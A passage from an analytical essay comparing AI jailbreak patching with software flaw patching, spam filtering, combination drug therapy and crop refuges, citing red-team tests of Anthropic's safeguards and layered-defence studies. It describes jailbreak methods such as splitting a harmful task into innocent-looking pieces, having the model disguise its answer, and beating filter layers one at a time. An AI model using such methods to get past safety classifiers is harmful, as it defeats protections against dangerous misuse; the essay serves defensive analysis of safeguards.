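The increase in blocked coding requests is a clear side effect of the patch, and Anthropic acknowledged it on the day it announced the fix. The increase may have been temporary. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's filters produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, before the patch added more. Fable 5.1's filters still triggered more often than those on Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

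The tests of Fable 5.1 provide some evidence of displacement. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. Requests that stated the objective were blocked. The testers had more success when they split a task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and they reported ten such sessions. Six produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one only with help from a weaker model, which supplied the critical steps for turning the pieces into an attack.

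The patch probably didn't create this weakness, even if attackers now split tasks more often. Any filter that judges each conversation separately will struggle with a task spread over several. Anthropic evidently knew this at launch, because it began keeping Fable 5's traffic for 30 days partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. Split tasks are also harder to recognise than direct requests, so if a filter stops the direct ones, subtle attacks should make up a larger share of those that get through, as in enrichment. Without counts from before the patch, nobody can tell whether that share rose.

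The case shows no rebound so far. Anthropic tests its safeguards with an automated attacker that gets 400 calls to the model. The attacker learns which requests the filters blocked and can return to an earlier point in the conversation. Anthropic reran this test on several models with the same revised set of tasks and found Fable 5.1 about as hard to break as Fable 5. Another automated attacker, from Gray Swan, got useful information on only 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. In July, after the patch, Timm and colleagues had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 among their 1,500 fixed attacks.

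People have claimed further successes, including a jailbreak announced on July 24, but that announcement does not confirm that the patch failed. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less serious ones.

The system card reports that, without the classifiers or any added safety instructions, Fable 5 gave harmful answers to 3.1% of harmful requests and Fable 5.1 to 5.3%. The June patch is unlikely to have caused this increase, because it changed a classifier outside the model. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on this test came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. With the standard instructions on Anthropic's website, both Fable versions gave harmful answers about 0.5% of the time.

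## What software patches and spam filters show over longer periods

The public record of jailbreaks covers only four years, so it is hard to tell a lasting trend from a few good or bad months. Software companies have been patching security flaws for decades, and people have been filtering spam for nearly as long. These longer records show how the supply of flaws changes as people keep removing them, and how attackers respond when a trick stops working.

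### Does fixing flaws use them up?

The usual case for hunting security flaws is that every flaw a friendly researcher finds and a company fixes is one fewer for criminals to exploit. Rescorla pointed out in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that this works only if the hunt noticeably reduces the number of flaws left. If a program has so many flaws that criminals were very unlikely to find a particular one, fixing it achieves very little.

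Publishing a fix also has a cost, because it tells attackers where the flaw was and many people are slow to install patches. Let *P* be the damage from these public attacks, *S* the damage from secret attacks if a criminal finds the flaw first, and *r* the chance that a criminal would find it. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

*r*(*S* + *P*) > *P*

If secret attacks would do half as much damage as public ones, *r* has to be above two thirds.

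To estimate *r*, Rescorla used a standard model of software reliability. Suppose a program has *N* flaws at release, and each remaining flaw is equally likely to be the next one found. After time *t*, people discover flaws at the rate

*N* *b* e^(−*bt*)

where *b* measures how quickly they find them. The rate is proportional to the number of flaws left, so if people search equally hard throughout, a falling rate means that the supply is running down.

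Rescorla looked for such a fall in a US government database and found no reliable one in any of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0. He also grouped 1,391 flaws by when they had entered the software. Of the four years he compared, only 1999 had flaws that showed a clear decline. Even a calculation that he knew overstated how quickly flaws run out gave them a half-life of about two and a half years. He concluded that the data didn't show enough improvement to justify the effort of finding and publishing flaws.

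A flat discovery rate is fairly weak evidence against depletion, though. If more people search or their tools improve, they can keep finding flaws at the same rate while the supply shrinks. Rescorla had no measure of search effort apart from the number of flaws found.

### OpenBSD over seven and a half years

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, examined the same question in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They traced each flaw through the code's history to find when it first appeared. Of 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 were already in the first version studied.

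Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter's model implies about one report every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end. It also estimates that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42. These estimates are rough, since only one of the seven models they tried fitted the data acceptably. Ozment's earlier analysis in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* used less data and predicted a faster decline. Ozment and Schechter also couldn't measure how much effort people put into finding flaws, so reports may have fallen partly because people lost interest in old code.

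The decline was also slow. People took at least 2.6 years to find half of the original flaws, and the decline became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year. Someone with four years of data, as we now have for jailbreaks, would have seen only a hint of it.

Meanwhile, new code brought new flaws, including the other 53 in the study. As in the earlier example with 100 faults, the number of old flaws fell, while the total depended on how quickly new ones arrived. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became more secure, although their developers weren't necessarily writing safer code.

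Other projects may not do as well. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* finds no consistent rise or fall in security bugs across projects, but strong upward and downward trends within individual projects.

### When the same flaw comes back

A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is available. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero security team, found that at least nine of the 18 zero-days detected in the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that developers had already patched. Google (2023) counted 17 variants among the 41 zero-days detected in all of 2022 (41%), up from 25% in 2020. Eight of the 17 were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in the previous two years.

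In many of Stone's examples, the patch was too narrow and left open part of a flaw that already existed, so these numbers are weaker evidence that patches breed new flaws than they seem. One iPhone patch checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. In Windows and in Chromium, the code that Chrome is built on, developers blocked the route that a known attack had taken but didn't fix the underlying fault, so attackers reached it by another route.

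Developers sometimes undo their own repairs. Stone (2022) describes a flaw in Apple's Safari browser that developers fixed in 2013 and accidentally reintroduced in 2016. Attackers were exploiting it by 2022. The flaw's return was a new failure in the sense that the fixed version didn't have it, but it resulted from later changes to the code, not from the patch or the attackers.

An attacker's adaptation is easier to recognise when the fix is complete. Google calls a patch *correct* if it fully stops exploitation of the flaw, and *comprehensive* if it covers every place where the flaw occurs. The attacker has to find a different flaw after a patch that is both, but can reuse much of the old work after an incomplete one. Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, expects attackers to choose the easiest option. The number of variants therefore depends on both how good the patches are and how persistently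 attackers probe them.

Incomplete patches may be much rarer than the 41% suggests. About 7% of security fixes in open-source projects failed to fix the vulnerability completely, and nearly 5% harmed the software in some other way. Attackers look for bad patches, so these should account for a larger share of attacks than of patches. The rise since 2020 is also hard to interpret because, according to Google, defenders may have become better at spotting variants.

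### Closing a whole class of flaws

Developers can sometimes make a whole class of flaws useless to attackers without finding each one. About half of the known exploitable bugs in Chrome used to be *use-after-free* errors, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. In 2022 Chrome announced a general protection against them. *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) reports that attackers exploited no use-after-free bugs in Chrome in 2023, for the first time since Google began seeing zero-days there.

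Attackers changed targets. In 2023 they concentrated on the part of the browser that runs JavaScript and on components that several products share. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 browsers accounted for less than 10% of zero-days, and business software and equipment for a record 48%. The total number of zero-days was 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

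This looks like displacement on a large scale, with no clear trend in the total. The total is a poor measure of safety, though. When a phone has several layers of protection, attackers may need three or more flaws for one break-in, so better security can raise the count. Attackers have also become better at hiding, which lowers the count. The shift away from browsers is more informative. Charrier and colleagues think it shows that the protections are working, but better hiding may also explain part of the shift.

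### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

AI has recently sped up the discovery of software flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by November 13. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. Many of these flaws may have existed for years, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that software has become worse.

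The number of flaws that attackers exploit has grown more slowly than the number published. According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit a steady 1.4% or so. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) defines this figure as the number of flaws newly found to be exploited, divided by the number published in the same period. It was 2.7% in late 2023. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, to 495, while the number published rose by 45%. Attackers often take months or years to use a published flaw, so the share could still rise.

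Flaws found with AI don't seem to be especially attractive to attackers. Of 1,061 that Garrity tracked, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%.

People can find software flaws faster than they fix them, and finding a flaw doesn't reduce the number left in the software until someone fixes it. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding software flaws with Claude, but by Garrity's count only 126 had become published entries by the middle of the year. VulnCheck's count for Anthropic had reached 442 by November 9. These figures don't measure fixes directly, and some findings may be duplicates or too minor to publish. Even so, the gap suggests that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

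Even a finished patch protects only the people who install it. In October 2022 the chip designer ARM released a fix for a flaw in software used by many Android phones. Google found attackers using the flaw in November, and Android didn't include the fix until the following April. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that hackers are getting better at using AI to study patches and attack the flaws they reveal, which may be easier than discovering new flaws. Garrity found that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

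A software patch can therefore lead to attacks without creating any new flaw, as Rescorla pointed out. Companies that run their AI models on their own servers largely avoid this problem because they can update the model for everyone at once.

### Spam tricks that died out and spam tricks that didn't

Spam resembles jailbreaks more closely than software flaws do, because spammers copy and vary their messages and keep the versions that get through. In 2006 Calton Pu and Steve Webb published a study of three years of spam from a public archive. They used SpamAssassin, a filter that runs many tests on each message, to track how often spammers used each trick.

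Researchers described two main patterns in spammers' use of tricks, using terms from biology. In *extinction*, spammers abandoned a trick after a while, as they did with some ways of disguising a message from filters. In *co-existence*, they kept using a trick even though filters could detect it.

Spam tricks can coexist with filters that detect them. SpamAssassin adds up points from its tests and marks a message as spam only if the total reaches a set limit. If the limit is five points and a trick adds one, a spammer can keep using it as long as the total stays below five. Sending spam is also so cheap that a trick can be profitable even if most filters catch it.

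Spammers can easily drop a disguise, but many need a web link to bring in customers. In all but one month over three years, 85–95% of the archive's messages contained at least one link. Jailbreaks similarly combine a harmful request with wrapping that attackers can change freely. The 2023 safeguard on GPT-3.5 reacted mostly to the wrapping, which was the part attackers could most easily replace.

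Pu and Webb used a single version of SpamAssassin, released in 2005, so they could track only the tricks it had tests for. If spammers replaced one of these with a trick the filter didn't recognise, Pu and Webb would have recorded the old trick's disappearance but missed its replacement. Tests with old jailbreaks have the same weakness. A trick might also have died out for reasons unrelated to filtering, such as a change in email software.

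Irwin and Friedman later repeated the study in *Spam Construction Trends*, using formal definitions of the patterns and 169,274 messages collected over five years. Wang, Irani and Pu examined 5.1 million messages from 1998 to 2013 in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*. Individual tricks died out, but the paper still described spam as a persistent problem that kept changing.

### How far the comparison holds for AI models

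A programmer can often find the exact line that causes a flaw and correct it. Once the iPhone code checks for sizes that are too small as well as too large, that attack fails every time, unless somebody later removes the check. Training a model against a jailbreak usually only lowers the jailbreak's success rate, so one that a developer counts as fixed may remain in the supply, unlike OpenBSD's repaired flaws.

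OpenBSD also had time to improve because much of its code stayed the same. At least 61% of the code in the last version that Ozment and Schechter studied hadn't changed in seven and a half years, so people kept searching the same code and the repairs stayed in place. AI developers retrain or replace their models much more often. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, came out less than three months after Fable 5. Developers can't confirm that an old repair is still there by reading a line of the new model, so they have to test for it again.

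Flaws in the ordinary software around a model can be fixed as precisely as flaws in any other software. OpenAI fixed two such flaws in ChatGPT Agent after government testers found them. The OpenBSD result applies much better to this kind of code than to the model itself.

Safety classifiers are more like spam filters than software patches, since both face people who can reword a message and try again. The history of spam filtering suggests that a classifier can eliminate particular tricks while attacks of some kind continue indefinitely. That is good enough for email, where a few unwanted messages do little harm. It is much less reassuring for a filter against biological weapons, because one detailed answer to the wrong person could be a disaster.

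## Combination therapy and layered safeguards

When no single filter catches everything, developers can use several at once, as doctors have long done with drugs. The tuberculosis drug isoniazid worked well on its own at first but led to resistance in 70% of cases after three months, according to *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis*. When doctors gave it with two other drugs, relapse rates fell as low as 4%.

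Suppose that one replication in 10^8 (a hundred million) produces a microbe that resists drug A. After 10^10 replications, an infection contains about 100 such microbes, which can keep multiplying if the patient takes only A. Now suppose that resistance to drug B is equally rare and needs an unrelated mutation. The chance that one replication produces both mutations is 10^−16, so the expected number of microbes that resist both drugs is 10^10 × 10^−16, or 0.000001. About one patient in a million would have such a microbe.

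These numbers are realistic for tuberculosis. *Spontaneous Emergence of Multiple Drug Resistance in Tuberculosis before and during Therapy* reports that patients usually have 10^8 to 10^10 bacteria by the time doctors can detect active lung disease, and that resistance to a single drug arises once in 10^6 to 10^9 cell divisions. So for any given drug, some of the bacteria are probably resistant before treatment starts.

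The calculation depends heavily on resistance to A being independent of resistance to B. In *cross-resistance*, a single change protects a microbe against more than one drug. If 1% of the 100 microbes that resist A also resist B, the expected number of survivors is one, a million times the number expected under independence.

Timing matters just as much. A and B leave practically no survivors when the patient takes them together, but about 100 if the doctor adds B only after A fails. By then the 100 that survived A have multiplied, and after another 10^10 replications about 100 of their descendants also resist B.

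### When combinations fail

HIV treatment is the best-known success of combination therapy. *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* (Feder, Harper and colleagues, 2021) reports that resistance to the first HIV drugs evolved in nearly all patients within six months. From 1995 doctors gave three drugs at once, each able to shrink the virus population on its own. A virus that resists one drug still faces the other two, and no single HIV mutation protects against several classes of drug. Better drugs cut the yearly chance of resistance from over 80% in the early 1990s to under 10% in the early 2010s, according to *The clarifying role of time series data in the population genetics of HIV*.

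Resistance still appeared, and it built up one mutation at a time, which three drugs should prevent. In one trial, 79 of 327 patients developed resistance within two years. The virus resisted one drug in 35 of them (lamivudine in every case), two drugs in 36 and all three in eight.

Feder and colleagues attribute this to patients on three drugs sometimes having only one that is working. Drugs leave the body at different speeds, so after a missed dose the longest-lasting one may be acting alone. Drugs also reach some tissues, such as the brain, better than others. A long-lasting drug that reaches everywhere is therefore the most vulnerable to resistance, because it is the one left working alone. The remedy is to improve its partner drugs. When doctors replaced one of lamivudine's partners with a drug that lasted longer and reached tissues better, the share of patients with resistance after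 two years fell from 24% to 6%.

The details remain uncertain. Feder and colleagues' simulations of missed doses reproduced the order in which resistance appears, but not the cases that arise after years of successful treatment. Their simulations of drugs reaching parts of the body unevenly did reproduce those late cases, but only for lamivudine.

The benefit of combination therapy is much less clear against bacteria. *The effect of combining antibiotics on resistance* (Siedentop, Kachalov and colleagues, 2024) pooled 29 trials with 5,054 patients. The odds of acquiring resistant bacteria were 1.23 times as high with more antibiotics as with fewer, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 2.25, so combinations could be helpful or harmful overall. They clearly helped against *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, and seemed to do harm against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common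 cause of hospital infections.

One reason is that a single mechanism can protect bacteria against several antibiotics, and bacteria can pass resistance genes to one another. Most of the trials were also too small to measure resistance well. The odds of having to change treatment because of side effects were 1.61 times as high for patients on more drugs.

Even in tuberculosis, resistance arises more often than multiplying the mutation rates for each drug would predict. *Insights into the processes that drive the evolution of drug resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis* cites a clinical study of 1,671 bacterial samples that each of the four standard drugs could kill at the start. During standard treatment, 3.7% acquired some resistance, while the calculation would have predicted almost none.

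### How hard to hit

Doctors have traditionally tried to prevent resistance with the highest dose a patient can tolerate. *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?* (Day and Read, 2016) argues that this can backfire. Susceptible microbes use up resources and provoke the immune system, both of which hold back any resistant microbes. A high dose kills the susceptible microbes quickly, so fewer new mutants arise, but it also frees any existing resistant mutants from competition.

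In their model, the probability that resistance takes hold is 1 − e^(−*H*), where the hazard *H* is the sum of two parts. One part comes from mutants that arise during treatment. The other comes from *n* resistant microbes that were there at the start, each with probability π of escaping extinction:

*S* = −*n* ln(1 − π)

If there are ten resistant microbes at the start and competition keeps π at 5%, they alone create a 40% chance of resistance (1 − 0.95^10). If a high dose removes the competitors and π rises to 30%, that chance rises to 97%. But if there are no resistant microbes at the start, *S* is zero and the high dose may well be better, because it leaves less opportunity for mutation.

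Day and Read conclude that the risk of resistance usually peaks at intermediate doses, so the best choice is either the highest tolerable dose or the lowest effective one, depending on the infection. In their simulations, changing only how strongly the drug affects resistant microbes reversed which of the two was better. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent When Resistance to It Threatens the Patient* (Hansen, Woods and Read, 2017) found that containing an infection instead of trying to eliminate it can sometimes more than double the time before treatment fails.

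For an AI model, the nearest equivalent of a drug's dose is the strictness of a filter. A stricter filter blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. There is no obvious reason why blocking one jailbreak should make another work better. Jailbreaks do compete for attackers' attention, since someone with an easy one has little reason to look for another, so blocking the easy one may start a search for weaknesses that were already there. Such displacement seems a poor reason to leave a dangerous jailbreak open.

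### Filters that miss the same attacks

Independence matters for AI safeguards as it does for drugs. Two layers that each miss 5% of attacks let through 0.25% if their misses are independent. If half of the attacks that pass one layer also pass the other, they let through 2.5%. The second layer then only halves the number of failures, instead of reducing it twentyfold.

Many jailbreak studies test a model without the filters a company would put around it. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreaks against the full pipeline, with filters on both requests and answers. Nearly every jailbreak tested could be detected by at least one filter, so earlier studies may have exaggerated how well these attacks work in practice.

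That is encouraging, but counting an attack as caught if at least one filter flags it is a generous standard. A developer who doesn't know which filter will catch the next attack has to run them all and accept all their false positives. Five filters that each block a different 1% of harmless requests would together block 5%. Xin and colleagues found that filters still need a better balance between catching attacks and allowing harmless requests.

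### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the most heavily tested layered safeguard. Anthropic put two safety classifiers around Claude, one for requests and one for answers. It trained them on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. Developers can respond to a new danger by changing the list and retraining.

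Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each layer on a sample of red-teaming prompts. A model without safeguards gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. This rate was low because attackers had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the classifiers. Safety training reduced the rate to 14%, adding the request classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The last layer stopped three quarters of the harmful answers that had passed the others. To tell whether the two classifiers fail independently, one would also need to know how much the answer classifier misses on its own.

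Anthropic also invited people to attack an early version for prizes of up to $15,000. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. They had to find one method that would get answers to ten dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Nobody succeeded. One apparent success came from a bug that kept sending text for a short while after the classifier raised an alarm.

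However, this early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The 3,000 hours of human attacks therefore tested a much stricter system than the practical later version, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the computing required. Anthropic reports that the later version cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It also acknowledges that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers.

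Further testing showed that attackers could get past both classifiers by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts and having the model disguise its answer. This worked because one classifier checked only the request and the other only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) fixed this by replacing the two classifiers with a single one that reads the answer together with the request. They then reduced the computation it required in two further steps.

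The table compares the four systems. A high-risk breach is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | High-risk breaches | Attack queries | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
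| Cheap classifier first, better one if needed | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Internal probe first, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one breach, which took 30 hours. This is a good result with very little overhead, but the number of breaches is small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced three to four breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of no more than one. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds.

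Nobody found a universal jailbreak against the final system. Nobody found one in the bug bounty for the third system either, but experts working outside the bounty found some with a lot of effort and automated tools. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

The improvement in false positives also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the earlier paper. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the older design's refusal rate was 0.073%, so the drop was about a third.

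### Choosing layers that fail differently

The *probe* in the final system is a simple formula that takes the numbers inside the model while it writes and estimates whether the exchange is harmful. It needs almost no extra computation because the model has already calculated those numbers. It also uses different evidence from a classifier that reads the text, so using both is like combining HIV drugs from different classes.

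Cunningham and colleagues checked whether this made the errors more independent. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and took less computation. However, these were stored attacks, and attackers who adapt to the combination might find more that get past both. The researchers also chose how much weight to give the probe and the classifier using the same data on which they measured the result.

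The order of the layers matters too. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic but sends only about 5.5% of it to the second classifier. An attack that the probe misses never reaches the second layer, so if the probe misses 1% of attacks, the whole system misses at least 1%, even if the second classifier is perfect. Anthropic reduces this risk by making the probe very sensitive, so that it sends on about 110 times as many exchanges as the system refuses.

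Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) describe a more serious case of this problem in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. Their first design for protecting two small open models applied its defences only to requests that a classifier had flagged. The classifier labelled 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. The researchers removed the classifier and applied the defences to every request.

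Their final design has two layers. The first marks the user's message as data and adds a reminder of the model's safety rules. The second feeds the answer back to the same model in a fresh context, to be classified as harmful or harmless. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeded and the share of harmless but alarming-looking prompts that the system refused.

| Model and defence | Fixed prompts | Adaptive attacker, ten tries | Harmless prompts refused |
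|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

The layers helped on both models, but on Qwen an attacker with only ten tries still succeeded on nearly half the requests. The rise in refusals of harmless prompts would be smaller on ordinary traffic, because the prompts came from a test designed to provoke mistakes.

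On Qwen, checking the answer accounted for most of the layered defence's advantage over only marking the user's text. With fixed prompts, attacks succeeded on 20.3% of requests when the defence only marked the text. Adding the safety reminder lowered this to 18.3%, and adding the answer check lowered it further to 9.7%. The first two defences both rely on the model following an added instruction, so an attacker who can get the model to ignore one has a good chance against the other.

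The adaptive attacks modestly support this. Attackers beat the reminder on 73% of the requests on which they beat the marking defence, compared with 60% of all requests. If the two defences failed independently, both figures would be 60%. A model that doesn't recognise an answer as harmful while writing it may not recognise the harm during the answer check either. Bayoumi and colleagues think this helps explain why the check held up much worse on Qwen than on Llama.

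### Beating one layer at a time

*STACK* (2025), a study of attacks on layered safeguards, found that layers protect less than one would expect from their number when attackers can beat them one at a time.

Suppose, as an idealised example, that there are three layers and each random variation of an attack has a 1% chance of beating any one of them. An attacker who has to beat all three at once, without knowing why attempts fail, needs about a million tries on average. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked an attempt can beat them one at a time, keeping each part of the attack that works. This takes about 300 tries if the parts don't interfere with one another.

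Hiding which layer blocked a request should therefore help. Many services reveal it, often for good reasons. Claude Fable 5's fallback notices, for example, are fairer to someone with an innocent question than a worse answer with no notice.

Bayoumi and colleagues' experiment suggests that secrecy may not help much in practice. On a sample of 100 requests, attackers who could read the replies beat the layered defence on 48. Attackers who learned only that each attempt had failed beat it on 41, a difference small enough to be chance. But neither group learned which layer had stopped them, so the experiment didn't test the most useful kind of clue. The defence was also weak enough that ten varied attempts were often enough to beat it without any clues. Against a defence that takes 30 hours to break, information about failures could help attackers much more.

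Developers also rarely introduce their layers together. They usually train the model first, add classifiers later, and patch each layer after somebody has broken it. In the earlier calculation, giving the drugs one after another in this way left 100 survivors. Attackers who already know how to get past a model's training only have to bypass the new classifier.

The damage is probably smaller for AI, because the trick that beats one layer can interfere with the trick that beats another. An attacker who disguises a request heavily enough to fool a classifier may also confuse the model, whereas a microbe can keep its resistance to the first drug while it acquires resistance to the second. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32%, and the other lowered it to 49%.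 Resistance mutations often have a similar drawback, since they can slow a microbe's growth when the drug is absent.

This loss of accuracy isn't reliable protection. The gap between the two attacks suggests this, and the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks hardly reduced accuracy.

Releasing every layer on the same day wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because attackers can practise wherever they face only one layer. An open model may have similar safety training but no classifier, and attackers have already practised on small open models. Coverage also varies by subject, and those without a dedicated monitor are like tissues that only one HIV drug reaches.

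### Rotating safeguards

Developers could switch between safeguards instead of running them all at once. Hospitals have tried this with antibiotics. In *cycling*, doctors prefer one antibiotic for all patients for a few weeks and then switch to another. In *mixing*, they switch with each new patient. Mathematical models had suggested that varying the drugs would slow resistance, because no one kind of resistant bacteria would have the advantage for long.

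Van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing on antibiotic resistance in intensive care units*, compared cycling with mixing in eight intensive care units in five European countries. Each unit used one method for nine months and then the other, in random order, rotating between the same three classes of antibiotic. On monthly test days, 23% of patients carried resistant bacteria during cycling and 22% during mixing, and the researchers recommend neither method. The trial had no group without rotation, so it can't show whether both methods helped equally or neither did.

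In a later analysis, *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing*, Van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues (2022) followed individual patients who had initially tested negative. They found that 7.3% acquired resistant bacteria during cycling and 5.1% during mixing. Mixing may be better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Doctors also took fewer samples during mixing, so they could have missed some cases.

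Cycling safety filters is even less likely to work than cycling antibiotics. Resistant bacteria may become rarer while a drug is out of use, if resistance slows their growth, but an attacker can keep a jailbreak in a text file indefinitely without effort. When the developer brings back an old filter, the old jailbreak will still work against it unless the developer has retrained the filter in the meantime, in which case the protection comes from the retraining rather than the cycling.

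Mixing could mean choosing a filter at random for each request. This takes less compute than running them all, but it is a bad defence against someone who can try again. Suppose one filter catches a particular attack and another misses it. If the system picks between them at random, the attack has a 99.9% chance of getting through at least once in ten tries. If it runs both, the attack never gets through, but the system also blocks every harmless request that either filter wrongly flags.

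Diversity between deployments looks more useful. When Bayoumi and colleagues took the attacks that had beaten their defences on Qwen and replayed each one once on Llama behind the same defence, only 7% worked. Jain and colleagues also found that successful attacks worked far less often on models other than the one they were developed against. If companies use different models and safeguards, a jailbreak for one product is less likely to work on all of them. But models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses in Gray Swan's competition, so a company that sells several versions of one model may have less diversity than its product list suggests.

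Diversity among models limits how far a single jailbreak spreads. But unlike bacteria, which can't choose patients based on how well their drugs work, attackers can still switch to the weakest model.

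## Refuges in farming and the search for an AI equivalent

Farmers slow resistance by leaving part of their land untreated, as a refuge where some pests survive. This method is best documented in *Bt* crops, mostly corn and cotton, which carry genes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and make proteins that kill the insects feeding on them. Farmers have planted these crops since 1996, and several governments require refuges alongside them. If patching AI models breeds resistance as pesticides do, something like a refuge might help there too.

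### How a refuge works

An insect inherits two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Biologists call the different versions of a gene *alleles*. Resistance is *recessive* if an insect needs two copies of the resistance allele to survive on the crop, and *dominant* if one copy is enough.

Suppose one allele in 1,000 confers resistance, and the resistance is recessive. If insects mate at random, the chance of inheriting two copies is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. About 2,000 insects in a million carry a single copy, and the crop kills them just as it kills insects with none.

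Suppose a million insects hatch on land that is 95% Bt crop and 5% refuge. About one survives on the crop, while 50,000 survive in the refuge, nearly all of them without the resistance allele. The survivor from the crop almost always mates with one of these. Their offspring each inherit one copy of the allele, and those that hatch on the crop die. Without the refuge, the only possible mates would be other resistant insects, and all their offspring could survive on the crop.

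The refuge slows resistance but doesn't stop it. About 100 of the 50,000 refuge insects carry one copy of the allele, and the survivor from the crop adds two more copies, so the allele becomes about 2% more common in a generation. The rise then speeds up, because doubling the allele's frequency quadruples the number of insects with two copies.

This only works if the crop makes enough toxin to kill the carriers, which is why researchers call it the *high-dose/refuge strategy*. Suppose that refuges cover a share *r* of the land, that the crop kills every insect without the allele and none with two copies, and that a share *h* of carriers survive on it. While the allele is rare, a carrier then leaves

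1 + *h*(1 − *r*)/*r*

times as many offspring as an ordinary insect. With a 10% refuge and only 5% of carriers surviving, this is 1.45, so the allele becomes 45% more common every generation. If every carrier died, it would start by rising about 1%. At 45% per generation, the allele goes from one in 1,000 to one in ten in about 13 generations.

A field researcher could easily miss a survival rate of 5%. Campagne, Smouse and colleagues (2016) found in *Impact of violated high-dose refuge assumptions on evolution of Bt resistance* that departures from those assumptions can make resistance evolve much faster, even when they are too small to detect. Resistance also evolves much faster if resistant insects mate with one another more often than by chance, for example because they mate before leaving the field where they grew up.

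*Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* (Carrière and Tabashnik, 2023) simulated how long the allele would take to rise in frequency from one in 1,000 to more than half. The table gives the number of generations for the case where resistant insects do equally well on both kinds of plant. "Partly dominant" means *h* is 0.26.

| Refuge | Recessive resistance | Partly dominant resistance |
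|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70 | 5 |
| 10% | 129 | 7 |
| 20% | 270 | 10 |

Refuges in the United States have ranged from about 5% to 50% of the crop. When resistance was partly dominant, even a 50% refuge delayed it for only 29 generations in the simulation.

### The record in the field

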